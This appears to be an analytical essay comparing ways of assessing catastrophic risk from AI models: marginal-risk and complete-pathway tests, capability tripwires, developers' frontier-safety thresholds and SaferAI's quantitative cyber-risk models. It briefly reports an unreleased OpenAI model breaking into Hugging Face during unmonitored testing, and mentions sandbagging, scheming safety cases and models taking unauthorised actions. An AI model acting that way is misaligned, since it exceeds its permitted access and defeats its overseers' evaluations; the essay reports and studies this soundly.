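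Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework can't settle a release decision, because it has no way to weigh added benefits against added risks. It also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that a comparison on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm an open-weight model will cause, because users can later retrain the model and weaken its protections. The same work reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

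Marginal risk is therefore a sensible measure for one developer deciding whether to release one model, but a poor measure of total risk, which can grow through a series of small increases.

### Meta's new wording

In April 2026 Meta replaced its policy with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. According to the framework's change log, the main standard for high and critical risk changed from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute to". A model contributes substantially if it is "a material factor in a given outcome".

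| Level | Test in 2025 | Response in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Response in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enables a scenario, and mitigation fails | Stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and mitigation fails | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario | Do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploy with mitigations |
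| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | Gives no significant uplift | Release | Has relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute | Deploy |

The new test is easier to meet. Both models in the two-company example could now count, because each could be a material factor without being indispensable. The change matters most at the critical level, since a high rating never required a model to be unique. The definition still doesn't specify how large a factor must be to be material.

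The new framework's responses look much more permissive, but the difference is smaller than the headings suggest. Under the 2025 framework, Meta was already supposed to use mitigations to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, and to do the same for a critical-risk model if possible. Under the new framework, Meta may deploy a high-risk model once it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. It may continue developing a critical-risk model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels".

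Meta also made a less conspicuous change to the baseline. An outcome now counts as new if nobody could achieve it with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI", even if earlier AI models already made it possible. But Meta kept its definition of an uplift study, which lets the control group use existing AI models, so the two comparisons can give different answers.

Some of the new cyber tests count capability before anyone has established a pathway. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back that deployment until the company has run harder tests. One such test checks whether the model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back. Elsewhere, Meta still reasons from missing steps. It leaves nuclear risk outside its main thresholds because it considers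 access to materials, not expert information, the strong bottleneck.

Meta gives no reason for dropping "uniquely enable" as the main standard. It promises in the framework to justify updates in the change log, but its entry for this one only describes the change. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new version "more rigorous" and says that it strengthens deployment decisions, but doesn't discuss the phrase. Meta also removed the sentence about over-ascribing risk from the section on thresholds without explanation. The change shows that a large developer moved away from the stricter test, but it isn't evidence that the test had failed.

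### When somebody else supplies the step

Even without the word "uniquely", the premise that a model adds no harm while a step is missing is still wrong. An actor who lacks a skill may find a partner who has it, pay for a service, or use a second model for the part the first can't do. The model being assessed may then supply what was still missing.

Defenders of the pathway test can reply that a novice with a specialist partner is a different actor, whom the assessor should have included. The scenarios in Meta's two frameworks cover both small groups with modest skills and well-resourced expert teams. In the 2026 version, Meta adds that it may study risks from dividing a task between models.

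This is a good reply, but it makes the test much more demanding. Before calling a step out of reach, an assessor has to consider whom the actor could recruit and what the actor could buy at any time while the model remains in use. A mistake is especially hard to correct once the weights are public.

Partial help can also matter when many people try. If 10,000 people attempt some harm, 10% of them get through the early steps, and one in 100,000 of those completes the last, the expected number of successes is 0.01. A model that raises the 10% to 50% but doesn't help with the last step raises the expected number to 0.05. The danger is still small, but it is five times larger, and an assessment that counts only complete pathways would treat the model as adding nothing.

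A defender might answer that an impossible step stays impossible however many people attempt it, and that critics must estimate how many would. That demand is fair, though nobody has a good figure for the gravest harms. For mass crime, the scale can be part of the scenario, as it was when Meta included widespread losses from automated scams in its 2025 list. But anyone who accepts that the last step is only improbable needs a probability below which it counts as out of reach, and neither of Meta's frameworks gives a general one.

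Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, three of the marginal-risk authors, suggest a different use for missing steps in their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities does, but they call understanding the bottlenecks "only the *starting point* of analysis". In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials remain slow, and they want people to ask next whether trials could be faster.

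When a pathway to harm is missing a step, assessors also need to know how long it will stay missing and who is keeping it that way. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want defences that go beyond aligning models and limiting their spread, and they call societal resilience the most neglected of these. On this view, assessors who find a bottleneck still need to consider how to protect it.

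### The cost of false alarms

The practical premises are harder to dismiss, because safeguards do get in the way of useful work. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the safety measures in closed models make some research harder and some impossible, and cite a study that needed unfiltered models to simulate toxic behaviour online. Meta admits that offensive cybersecurity requests are difficult to separate from defensive ones, and says it will work to reduce over-blocking. It also sees a case for giving trusted scientists less restricted access to chemical and biological capabilities. Such access would make a false alarm less harmful, but only for researchers the developer has approved.

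The argument is stronger when attention is limited. In a hypothetical assessment of 200 combinations of a model and a possible harm, four have a complete pathway. A capability test flags those four and 60 others. A review of the pathways then correctly clears 54 of the 60 but wrongly clears one of the four. That leaves nine flagged combinations, three of which have a complete pathway, compared with four of 64 before the review.

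If the assessors have time to investigate only 16 cases properly and can't tell which alarms are real, they will find one of the four dangers on average using the capability test alone, because they can check only a quarter of its 64 alarms. With the pathway review, they can investigate all nine alarms and find three of the dangers.

The result reverses if the assessors have time to investigate all 64. The review then spares them 54 false alarms but makes them miss one real danger. That trade may be worthwhile for a software flaw that somebody can patch next month, but it is not if the missed danger could kill thousands of people. The false-alarm argument therefore depends on how much the assessors can investigate and how much harm a miss could do.

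A recorded concern can lead to expensive action, even if, as critics can point out, recording it takes very little effort. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes how media reports about AI and biological weapons, often featuring prominent figures, influenced public debate and grew into government attention and activity. It asks whether the evidence justified that much attention and money.

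The claim that false alarms weaken trust in later warnings is plausible, but neither Meta nor Peppin and colleagues measure the effect. It would be hard to measure because if a developer adds safeguards after a warning and no harm follows, the warning may have been false or the safeguards may have worked.

### What it takes to check a pathway

Peppin and colleagues offer the most careful version of the premise that people can check a named pathway. Staff at Cohere, a company that develops language models, led the review, with academic co-authors including Kapoor and Bommasani. They say that deciding whether an AI system increases biological risk requires a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. They applied this standard to two ideas: that language models help people find information and plan an attack, and that specialised biological software helps them design something harmful.

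Four studies examined AI uplift in information and planning. The earliest, with 9 to 12 student participants, reported potential uplift but had no internet-only group for comparison. Two later studies, with 45 and 100 participants, included an internet-only group, and neither found statistically significant uplift. In the fourth, the AI developer Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not make clear whether the result was statistically significant. The same contractor took part in three of the four studies.

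Peppin and colleagues concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. They found no empirical study connecting better access to information with the later stages of an attack, which require materials, facilities and training. They judged the specialised software limited and unreliable, and knew of no case of anyone using it to cause real harm. They recommended studying the whole chain and focusing on models built for biology instead of all general-purpose models.

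The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. A small study that finds no significant difference may have missed a real one, and the models in these studies, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, are several generations old. Demanding robust tests also means deciding what to assume until somebody has run them. If the assumption is that there is no risk, weak testing makes a model look safe. Peppin and colleagues don't make that assumption. They explicitly limited their conclusions to existing models, called for continual reassessment, and wrote that dismissing the possibility of AI-assisted biological harm "would be irresponsible".

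Nobody can fully test a pathway that ends in catastrophe, because testers have to stop well short of the harm and use simulations or harmless substitutes. Meta made its assessments more practical by requiring a scenario that it could simulate, but this requirement excludes dangers that nobody knows how to simulate. In a footnote to the 2026 framework, the company concedes that there may always be scenarios it hasn't anticipated.

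It is also hard for outsiders to check whether a pathway is complete, because in both frameworks Meta withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios for security reasons. This is sensible, since a full description might help an attacker. Meta also acknowledged in 2025 that evaluation science could not yet measure uplift definitively, so senior managers approved the final judgement. The 2026 framework adds published reports on test results and the reasons for deployment decisions, with redactions where necessary. Readers of such a report can dispute the scores, but they would need to know which step is said to be missing before they could dispute that claim. A developer could show the full pathway in confidence to a government institute or an independent expert. Without a similar arrangement, the public has to take the claim of "no complete pathway" on trust.

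## The case for counting capability as well

A developer can test its own model far more thoroughly than it can check which other steps an attacker could take. People who want assessors to count capability as well accept that an attacker needs every step. They argue that assessors should still count a dangerous ability before the pathway is complete, because nobody knows enough about the missing steps, or can rely on them to stay missing for long enough, to justify leaving the ability out.

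### Tripwires

Developers put this view into practice with capability thresholds. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explained the reasoning behind them. In an "if-then commitment," a developer promises to have protections Y in place if a model has capability X, the tripwire, and to delay deployment or development if necessary. Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires included the ability to advise a non-expert on producing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction and the ability to greatly accelerate AI research.

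Few worrying abilities qualify as tripwires under Karnofsky's criteria. He wanted each one to have a plausible threat model, the potential for at least tens of billions of dollars in damage, and some chance of arriving soon. The necessary protections also had to be difficult to put in place. If a protection is quick and cheap, a developer can adopt it as soon as the danger seems at all plausible and doesn't need a threshold. Advance commitments are for measures that take long preparation, such as securing a model's weights against theft or getting a model to refuse dangerous requests reliably.

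Karnofsky also proposed pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For example, evaluators might check whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still not raise the risk in the real world, but evaluators would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argued that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability, and act accordingly.

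The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compares four kinds of trigger.

| Threshold | Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | An ability relevant to a threat scenario | Easier to measure than risk | Measures risk less directly |
| Outcome-based | How far the model helps an actor complete a stated scenario | Connects the model to a harm | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
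| Risk | An estimated likelihood and severity of harm | Measures risk directly | The estimates are complex and uncertain |
| Compute | The computing power used in training | Simple to measure | More computing power doesn't always mean more risk |

The Forum found that capability thresholds were the most common kind for biology, and described them as a compromise. It also found that nearly all its members' biology thresholds were variations on one question, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The Forum acknowledged that such people might still lack a laboratory or materials, so it advised developers to use the threshold mainly for deciding whether to assess the model further or add safeguards. A model can cross the threshold without its developer concluding that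 the harm has become possible.

### What evaluators can measure

Evaluators can test a model's capability before release and repeat the test on the next model. They can't test an attacker's intent this way, and attackers vary in money, contacts and patience. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that nuclear engineers can often estimate risks from how often components have failed. Estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from experts.

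Capability tests are worth counting because a poor result on a well-designed test is much more informative than a good one. If a harm depends on a model's help, a model that can't give that help doesn't add to the risk, however rich or determined the attacker is. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, some of the company's tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but passing them doesn't establish that it has. This difference is the best reply to the obvious objection that assessors will count whatever is easy to count.

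Karnofsky pointed out in 2024 that easy tests were still useful because models failed them, but would stop providing reassurance as models improved. An expert-level score on a biology test can't show that a model is safe, so the assessor has to find a harder test or look at the rest of the pathway.

Even a poor test result can mislead, because it shows only what the evaluators managed to get out of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing versions of a model that rarely refuse, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. The company still treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may find better methods later. OpenAI also studies "sandbagging", where a model performs differently in a test from how it would under real conditions.

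Capability is easier to measure than intent, but developers can still badly underestimate it. In 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

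### Pathways missing from the list

An assessor who counts only complete pathways can check only the ones somebody has listed. Kaplan and Garrick addressed the same objection about reactor safety by adding a category for "other" scenarios. In an AI assessment, the model's capability may be the only observable part of an unlisted pathway. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory work could help with any plan that involves it, including ones no assessor has imagined.

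Developers who track capabilities also work from a list, and theirs can have gaps too. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that the framework doesn't cover combinations of these, such as a person misusing a misaligned model. A capability list's only advantage is that each entry can cover many pathways, so the list is more likely to include something relevant to the ones nobody thought of.

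The same review recommends that external reviewers make lists of pathways more complete by drawing up their own, comparing them with the developer's and assessing the effect of any differences. The six reviewers did this for a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use, partly to test whether the company's threat model was complete. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

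Comparing two lists can also give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by taking two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. In an invented case, a developer lists 12 pathways, independent reviewers list 10, and six appear on both lists. The reviewers have found half of the developer's pathways. If they have also found half of all the pathways that exist, the total is about 20:

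total ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The two lists contain 16 different pathways between them, and an estimated four or so are on neither. The true number missing is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to think of the same pathways and overlook the same ones. If the two lists were identical, the estimate would be zero, but that might only mean that the reviewers thought like the developer.

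Defenders of the pathway test can accept this advice and make their lists longer. But if they agree that some pathways remain unlisted, they have to decide what to assume about a capable model in the meantime. Counting only complete pathways amounts to assuming that the unlisted ones don't matter.

### Steps that somebody fills later

An assessment describes the world at the time of writing. A pathway that lacks a step then may be complete a year later because another company releases a tool, somebody with the right skill joins the group, or a newer model can do what the assessed model couldn't. The assessed model already had its capability, but if the assessment listed only complete pathways, nobody would have a reason to look at that model again.

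Taken too far, this argument would cover almost any ability, since almost any ability could be dangerous given enough future inventions. Karnofsky tried to limit it by focusing on abilities that might emerge fairly soon and that, with some exceptions, some humans already have. He also pictured AI as something like a remote worker, which could write, plan and use the internet but not do work that required a physical presence.

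With two lists, OpenAI can lower a capability's priority when steps toward harm are missing and still keep the capability on record. Its "tracked categories" are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which it tests for with every deployment its framework covers. Its "research categories" are capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet all its criteria for tracking. In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the research list, citing the classified expertise that a nuclear weapon requires and physical barriers such as access to fissile material. It continued to study the risk and to build safeguards against requests for help with such weapons.

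OpenAI also sets out when it should reconsider an earlier judgement. Under the Preparedness Framework, it must reassess an existing model if a significant change, such as publishing the weights, makes the earlier reports out of date. Under the governance framework, it documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Software suppliers similarly give a specific reason when they call a product unaffected by a flaw.

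### Time to build safeguards

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits for a complete pathway may start too late. How early the warning must come depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose a model's measured ability doubles every four months, safeguards take eight months to build, and the developer tests every four months. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test. The developer then loses four months before noticing and needs another eight to prepare. Ability doubles three times in those twelve months, so the warning level has to be an eighth of the dangerous level:

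warning level = dangerous level / 2^((building time + testing interval) / doubling time)

Real test scores don't grow this neatly, but the example shows why an early trigger may look premature. At an eighth of the dangerous level, the model might not be much help to anyone. Google DeepMind has used a similar margin. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro describes alert thresholds. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the corresponding critical level.

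One of OpenAI's thresholds is almost entirely about lead time. A model reaches the "high" level for AI self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The threshold doesn't specify an attacker or a victim. OpenAI explains that by this point it must have made significant progress on the safety and security work that the "critical" level would require.

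Astra is a recent test of whether early triggers leave enough time. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as high-capability in cybersecurity. By 7 August, it could not rule out the critical level, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In 2025 the company had expected to update its framework before any model got that far, but on 18 August its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the update as planned.

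The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified safeguards for the critical level. In August OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements and continued the rest. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. It estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

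OpenAI went from warning to safeguards in 25 days, but it was building on protections from several earlier launches and judging for itself whether its work was sufficient. That speed is therefore weak evidence against early triggers. Under OpenAI's framework, staff are also meant to start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. The episode suggests that an early trigger helps, though the company was still rewriting its rules after a model had reached the level they were meant to prepare for.

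Triggering early causes more false alarms. A developer can make them less disruptive by starting with a small response, such as further testing or preliminary work on safeguards, and restricting users only when the evidence is stronger.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Published weights make it riskier to rely on a missing step, because the developer can't withdraw the model when somebody fills the gap. Imagine that a pathway lacks one step and that there is a 15% chance each year of that step becoming available. If a company runs the model on its own servers and reviews it annually, it faces a 15% chance that the pathway will become complete before the next review. If the company publishes the weights, the chance that this will happen within five years is

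1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

The developer could notice the change in either case, but only the company with the hosted model could still do much about it.

The harm may also be irreversible. Karnofsky suggests that fraud might not need a tripwire, because early incidents could prompt banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same sort of AI, before the losses became too large. Defenders can't learn from smaller failures in this way if a catastrophe happens all at once. The Frontier Model Forum lists sudden or irreversible harm among the features that make a risk suitable for these policies.

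People who favour open release can answer with the marginal-risk argument, which developers have partly accepted. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other company. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that Anthropic and Google had provisions for adjusting their safeguards in response to other developers' actions.

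These clauses weaken the claim that a capability matters regardless of who else has it. They also allow small increases in risk to add up from one model to the next, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

### The threat model inside the threshold

So far the two views may sound further apart than they are. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: it is possible to identify a causal pathway, enabled by frontier AI, to severe harm.
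- *Measurable*: tests can follow capabilities that are closely tied to that harm.
- *Severe*: in a plausible threat model, thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: nobody could cause the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using existing tools without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available in 2021 as an example.
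- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI's entry requirements closely resemble the conditions in Meta's 2025 framework, which OpenAI credits as an influence. So OpenAI, which relies on capability thresholds, borrowed its requirements from a company that started with outcomes. Both frameworks first require a causal pathway.

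The thresholds themselves also describe attackers. The Frontier Model Forum collected its members' biology thresholds as they stood in May 2025. Those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had the following parts:

| Developer and level | Actor | Comparison | What the model helps the actor do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical or scientific background | Online resources from 2023 | Obtain, produce or deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon |
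| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | None stated | Substantially improve their ability to develop such weapons |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | None stated | Become substantially more able to cause mass casualties |
| OpenAI, high | A novice with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |

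Each row includes an actor and at least part of a harm, so none of these is a threshold for raw capability alone. Google DeepMind's level comes close to an outcome-based threshold because it includes mass casualties. OpenAI's high level for cybersecurity even includes the idea of a bottleneck, since a model can reach it by removing existing bottlenecks to expanding cyber operations.

The remaining difference is how developers treat the steps that the model doesn't supply. For its CBRN-3 threshold, Anthropic told assessors to assume that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start, and asked what the model would add. Under a strict pathway test, assessors would have to establish that a stated actor had the money and the time. Developers can make many assumptions like Anthropic's or only a few, so the disagreement is one of degree.

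The Frontier Model Forum takes a position between requiring a complete pathway and counting raw capability. It says a risk belongs in these frameworks when there is a "credible pathway to extreme harm", but adds that a pathway can be credible even if it is unlikely. It also warns developers against being too speculative, but doesn't say where speculation begins.

### When nobody can rule it out

The two views differ more sharply over how to handle uncertainty. Assessors who count only complete pathways tend to leave out a risk when they are unsure about one of its steps. By contrast, OpenAI (2026) says in its governance framework, published in May, that out of caution it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. The document describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach, and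 in August OpenAI applied the same caution to Astra.

A weak test can't rule out much, so a developer with poor tests could end up restricting harmless models. That is a drawback, but it falls on the developer, who can improve the tests. Under the opposite rule, poor testing would make a model look safer. In Astra's case, later evidence supported the early caution, though a single case can't show how often such alarms are right.

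Capability also has to stay in the assessment because many safety claims depend on models lacking it. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, gave its best guess that this rating was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training.

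If a risk is rated low mainly because a model can't yet do one step in the pathway to harm, the rating loses its main justification once models can do that step, and developers are working hard to improve them. Assessors who accept such a rating therefore have to keep measuring capability, even if they think that only complete pathways count.

### How much protection is enough

Counting capability has one serious weakness, which is that developers can learn from a score that they need to add safeguards, but not how strong those safeguards need to be.

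Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to misuse a model to cause some harm, and a safeguard stops 99% of them. Ten still get the model's help. If each of those ten has a one in 1,000 chance of completing the remaining steps, the expected number of successes is 0.01 a year. If the model's help was all they lacked, the expected number is ten. The capability score and the safeguard are the same in both cases, but the safeguard might be adequate in the first and would be disastrous in the second.

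Developers' wording tends to leave this open. The Frontier Model Forum notes that its members' thresholds refer to "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, so each company has to judge how much help qualifies. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter ailabwatch considered the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor. But it complained that the sections on safeguards generally didn't specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment.

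Developers still use pathways to decide what protection a model needs. The Forum describes two thresholds. When a model crosses the first, an "enabling capability" threshold, the developer looks at it more closely. The developer then uses the second to decide whether the model, with its safeguards, is acceptable to deploy or train further. At that stage, OpenAI identifies the plausible ways the harm could happen in the planned deployment, matches safeguards to each, and sets a level of effectiveness for every safeguard. For Astra, it organised this work around two pathways: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions.

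This is a sensible division of labour, since a capability can start the process before anyone has worked out the rest of the pathway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, goes further and says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an aspiration for now. A developer writing one would still have to say how many people might try to cause the harm and how often the remaining steps would stop them, and a capability test can't provide either number.

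## The case for giving every step a probability

The third position is that assessors should estimate how many people might attempt a harm and how often each step would stop them, even if the estimates are rough. Most steps stop some attempts but not all. For example, attackers might get through a step one time in ten on their own and four times in ten with a model's help. An assessor who has to label the step "possible" or "impossible" can't record that increase.

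Nuclear engineers assigned probabilities to the steps of an accident long before anyone did this for AI. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back through AND and OR gates to the failures that could combine to cause it, much like Schneier's attack tree. An event tree starts from one event, such as a loss of coolant, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. Analysts give every branch a probability, then multiply along each path to get the chance of its outcome.

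In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend that AI developers adopt these tools, and describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. But they don't think probabilities are enough on their own. All five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, also demand firm guarantees against the worst events. Developers can't yet give such guarantees for AI, because the inner workings of today's models come from an automatic training process, not from human design.

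### A formula with four factors

Touzet and most of the co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation that specialises in AI risk management. In one of two companion papers, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, SaferAI estimates the damage from one kind of attack with a formula:

expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that every step succeeds × damage per success

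A hypothetical attack has three steps. Half of all attempts get through step A, a tenth of those get through step B, and a fifth of those get through step C. The chance of completing all three is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. If 100 actors each make two attempts per year, and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected annual damage is 100 × 2 × 0.01 × $1 million = $2 million.

| Change | Chance of completing every step | Expected annual damage |
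|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $2 million |
| Step A rises from 0.5 to 1 | 2% | $4 million |
| Step B rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 4% | $8 million |
| 300 actors make four attempts each | 1% | $12 million |
| Step C falls to 0 | 0% | $0 |

Since no probability can exceed 1, making a step with probability *p* more likely can multiply the total by at most 1/*p*. The limit is two for step A, five for step C and ten for step B, the least likely step. The numbers of actors and attempts have no such limit, and a model could increase both without making any single attempt more likely to work.

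If step C is impossible, the expected damage is zero however much the model helps with the other steps, and an assessor who counts only complete pathways would agree. The two approaches give different results when step C is very hard but possible. If its probability is 0.001, the expected damage is $10,000 a year. A model that made steps A and B certain would raise that to $200,000 without helping with step C.

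An average can still mislead, as Kaplan and Garrick warned. An expected loss of $2 million a year could mean two losses of $1 million in a typical year, or one chance in a thousand of losing $2 billion. SaferAI's method produces a range of totals, but the range shows how unsure experts are about the average, not how much the damage could vary from year to year. SaferAI acknowledges that its method probably underestimates risks in which rare disasters cause most of the harm, and recommends modelling those disasters separately.

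### SaferAI's six steps

The researchers first chose which scenarios to model. Combining the types of attacker, target and attack in SaferAI's cyber examples gives 560 possibilities, which is far too many, so they kept a small set, favouring attacks that had been common in the past and that AI seemed likely to affect.

They then break each scenario into the four factors and the necessary steps. They divide a step further only when experts would find the parts easier to estimate than the whole. Some steps have several routes through them. Suppose an attacker has two independent routes through step B, each with a 10% chance of working. An attacker who can try both has a 19% chance of getting through, since 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. An attacker who must commit to one, perhaps because using both would risk exposure, has a 10% chance. SaferAI calls the second case a CHOICE gate.

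The third task is to estimate what every factor would be without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert reviewers. SaferAI tested one reviewer by sending them twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one person.

SaferAI next chooses a benchmark for each factor and ranks the benchmark's tasks by difficulty. It then asks experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest one a model can solve, and to estimate how likely an attacker with full access to that model would be to complete the step. For each of about five levels of difficulty, the experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They discuss their answers as a group and then estimate again. The assessment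 therefore still uses raw capability scores, as evidence about particular factors.

In the last step, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and combines the values into a total. It repeats this many times with different experts. A Google DeepMind method estimates costs, but SaferAI estimates probabilities because it considers probabilities easier to define and combine across different kinds of risk.

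### Nine models of cyber attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It compares attackers with no useful AI, attackers with the best models of autumn 2025, and attackers with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the models and that defenders don't improve.

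The estimated risk was higher with 2025 models than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and the hypothetical model raised the estimates considerably further. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. It did not consistently favour amateurs or experts. If these estimates are right, an assessor who checks only whether a model can perform the steps will miss a good part of the risk.

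The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the seven out of nine doesn't represent cyber attacks in general. The two falls, in the models of ransomware attacks on large companies and of state espionage, are also doubtful. The estimators reasoned that current AI tools might mislead or hinder skilled attackers. But part of the fall came from the ranges they gave, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original no-AI estimates and so lowered the averages further.

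Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. Nine of them took part, each giving 50 estimates per round. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different security specialists. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Modest disagreements compound because the formula multiplies the estimates, so if one group puts three factors at half the other group's values, its total is an eighth as large.

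Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They think the results can help compare options, such as which defences to strengthen first. Even these comparisons need some care, because eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts.

### When one step depends on another

One objection to multiplying the probabilities is that the steps aren't independent. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half pass each step 10% of the time. On average, attackers pass each step half the time, and multiplying those averages gives a 25% chance of passing both. The true figure is 41%, because the people who pass the first step are mostly the skilled ones.

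Assessors can avoid this mistake by asking what share of the attackers who get through the first step also get through the second. Here the answer is 82%, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 41%. SaferAI words its questions to experts in roughly this way, so the objection doesn't defeat the formula, but it does apply to the links between the four factors. An attack that succeeds more often will probably attract more attackers, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that the method doesn't measure this link. Experts may allow for it when they estimate the number of attackers, but the model doesn't require them to.

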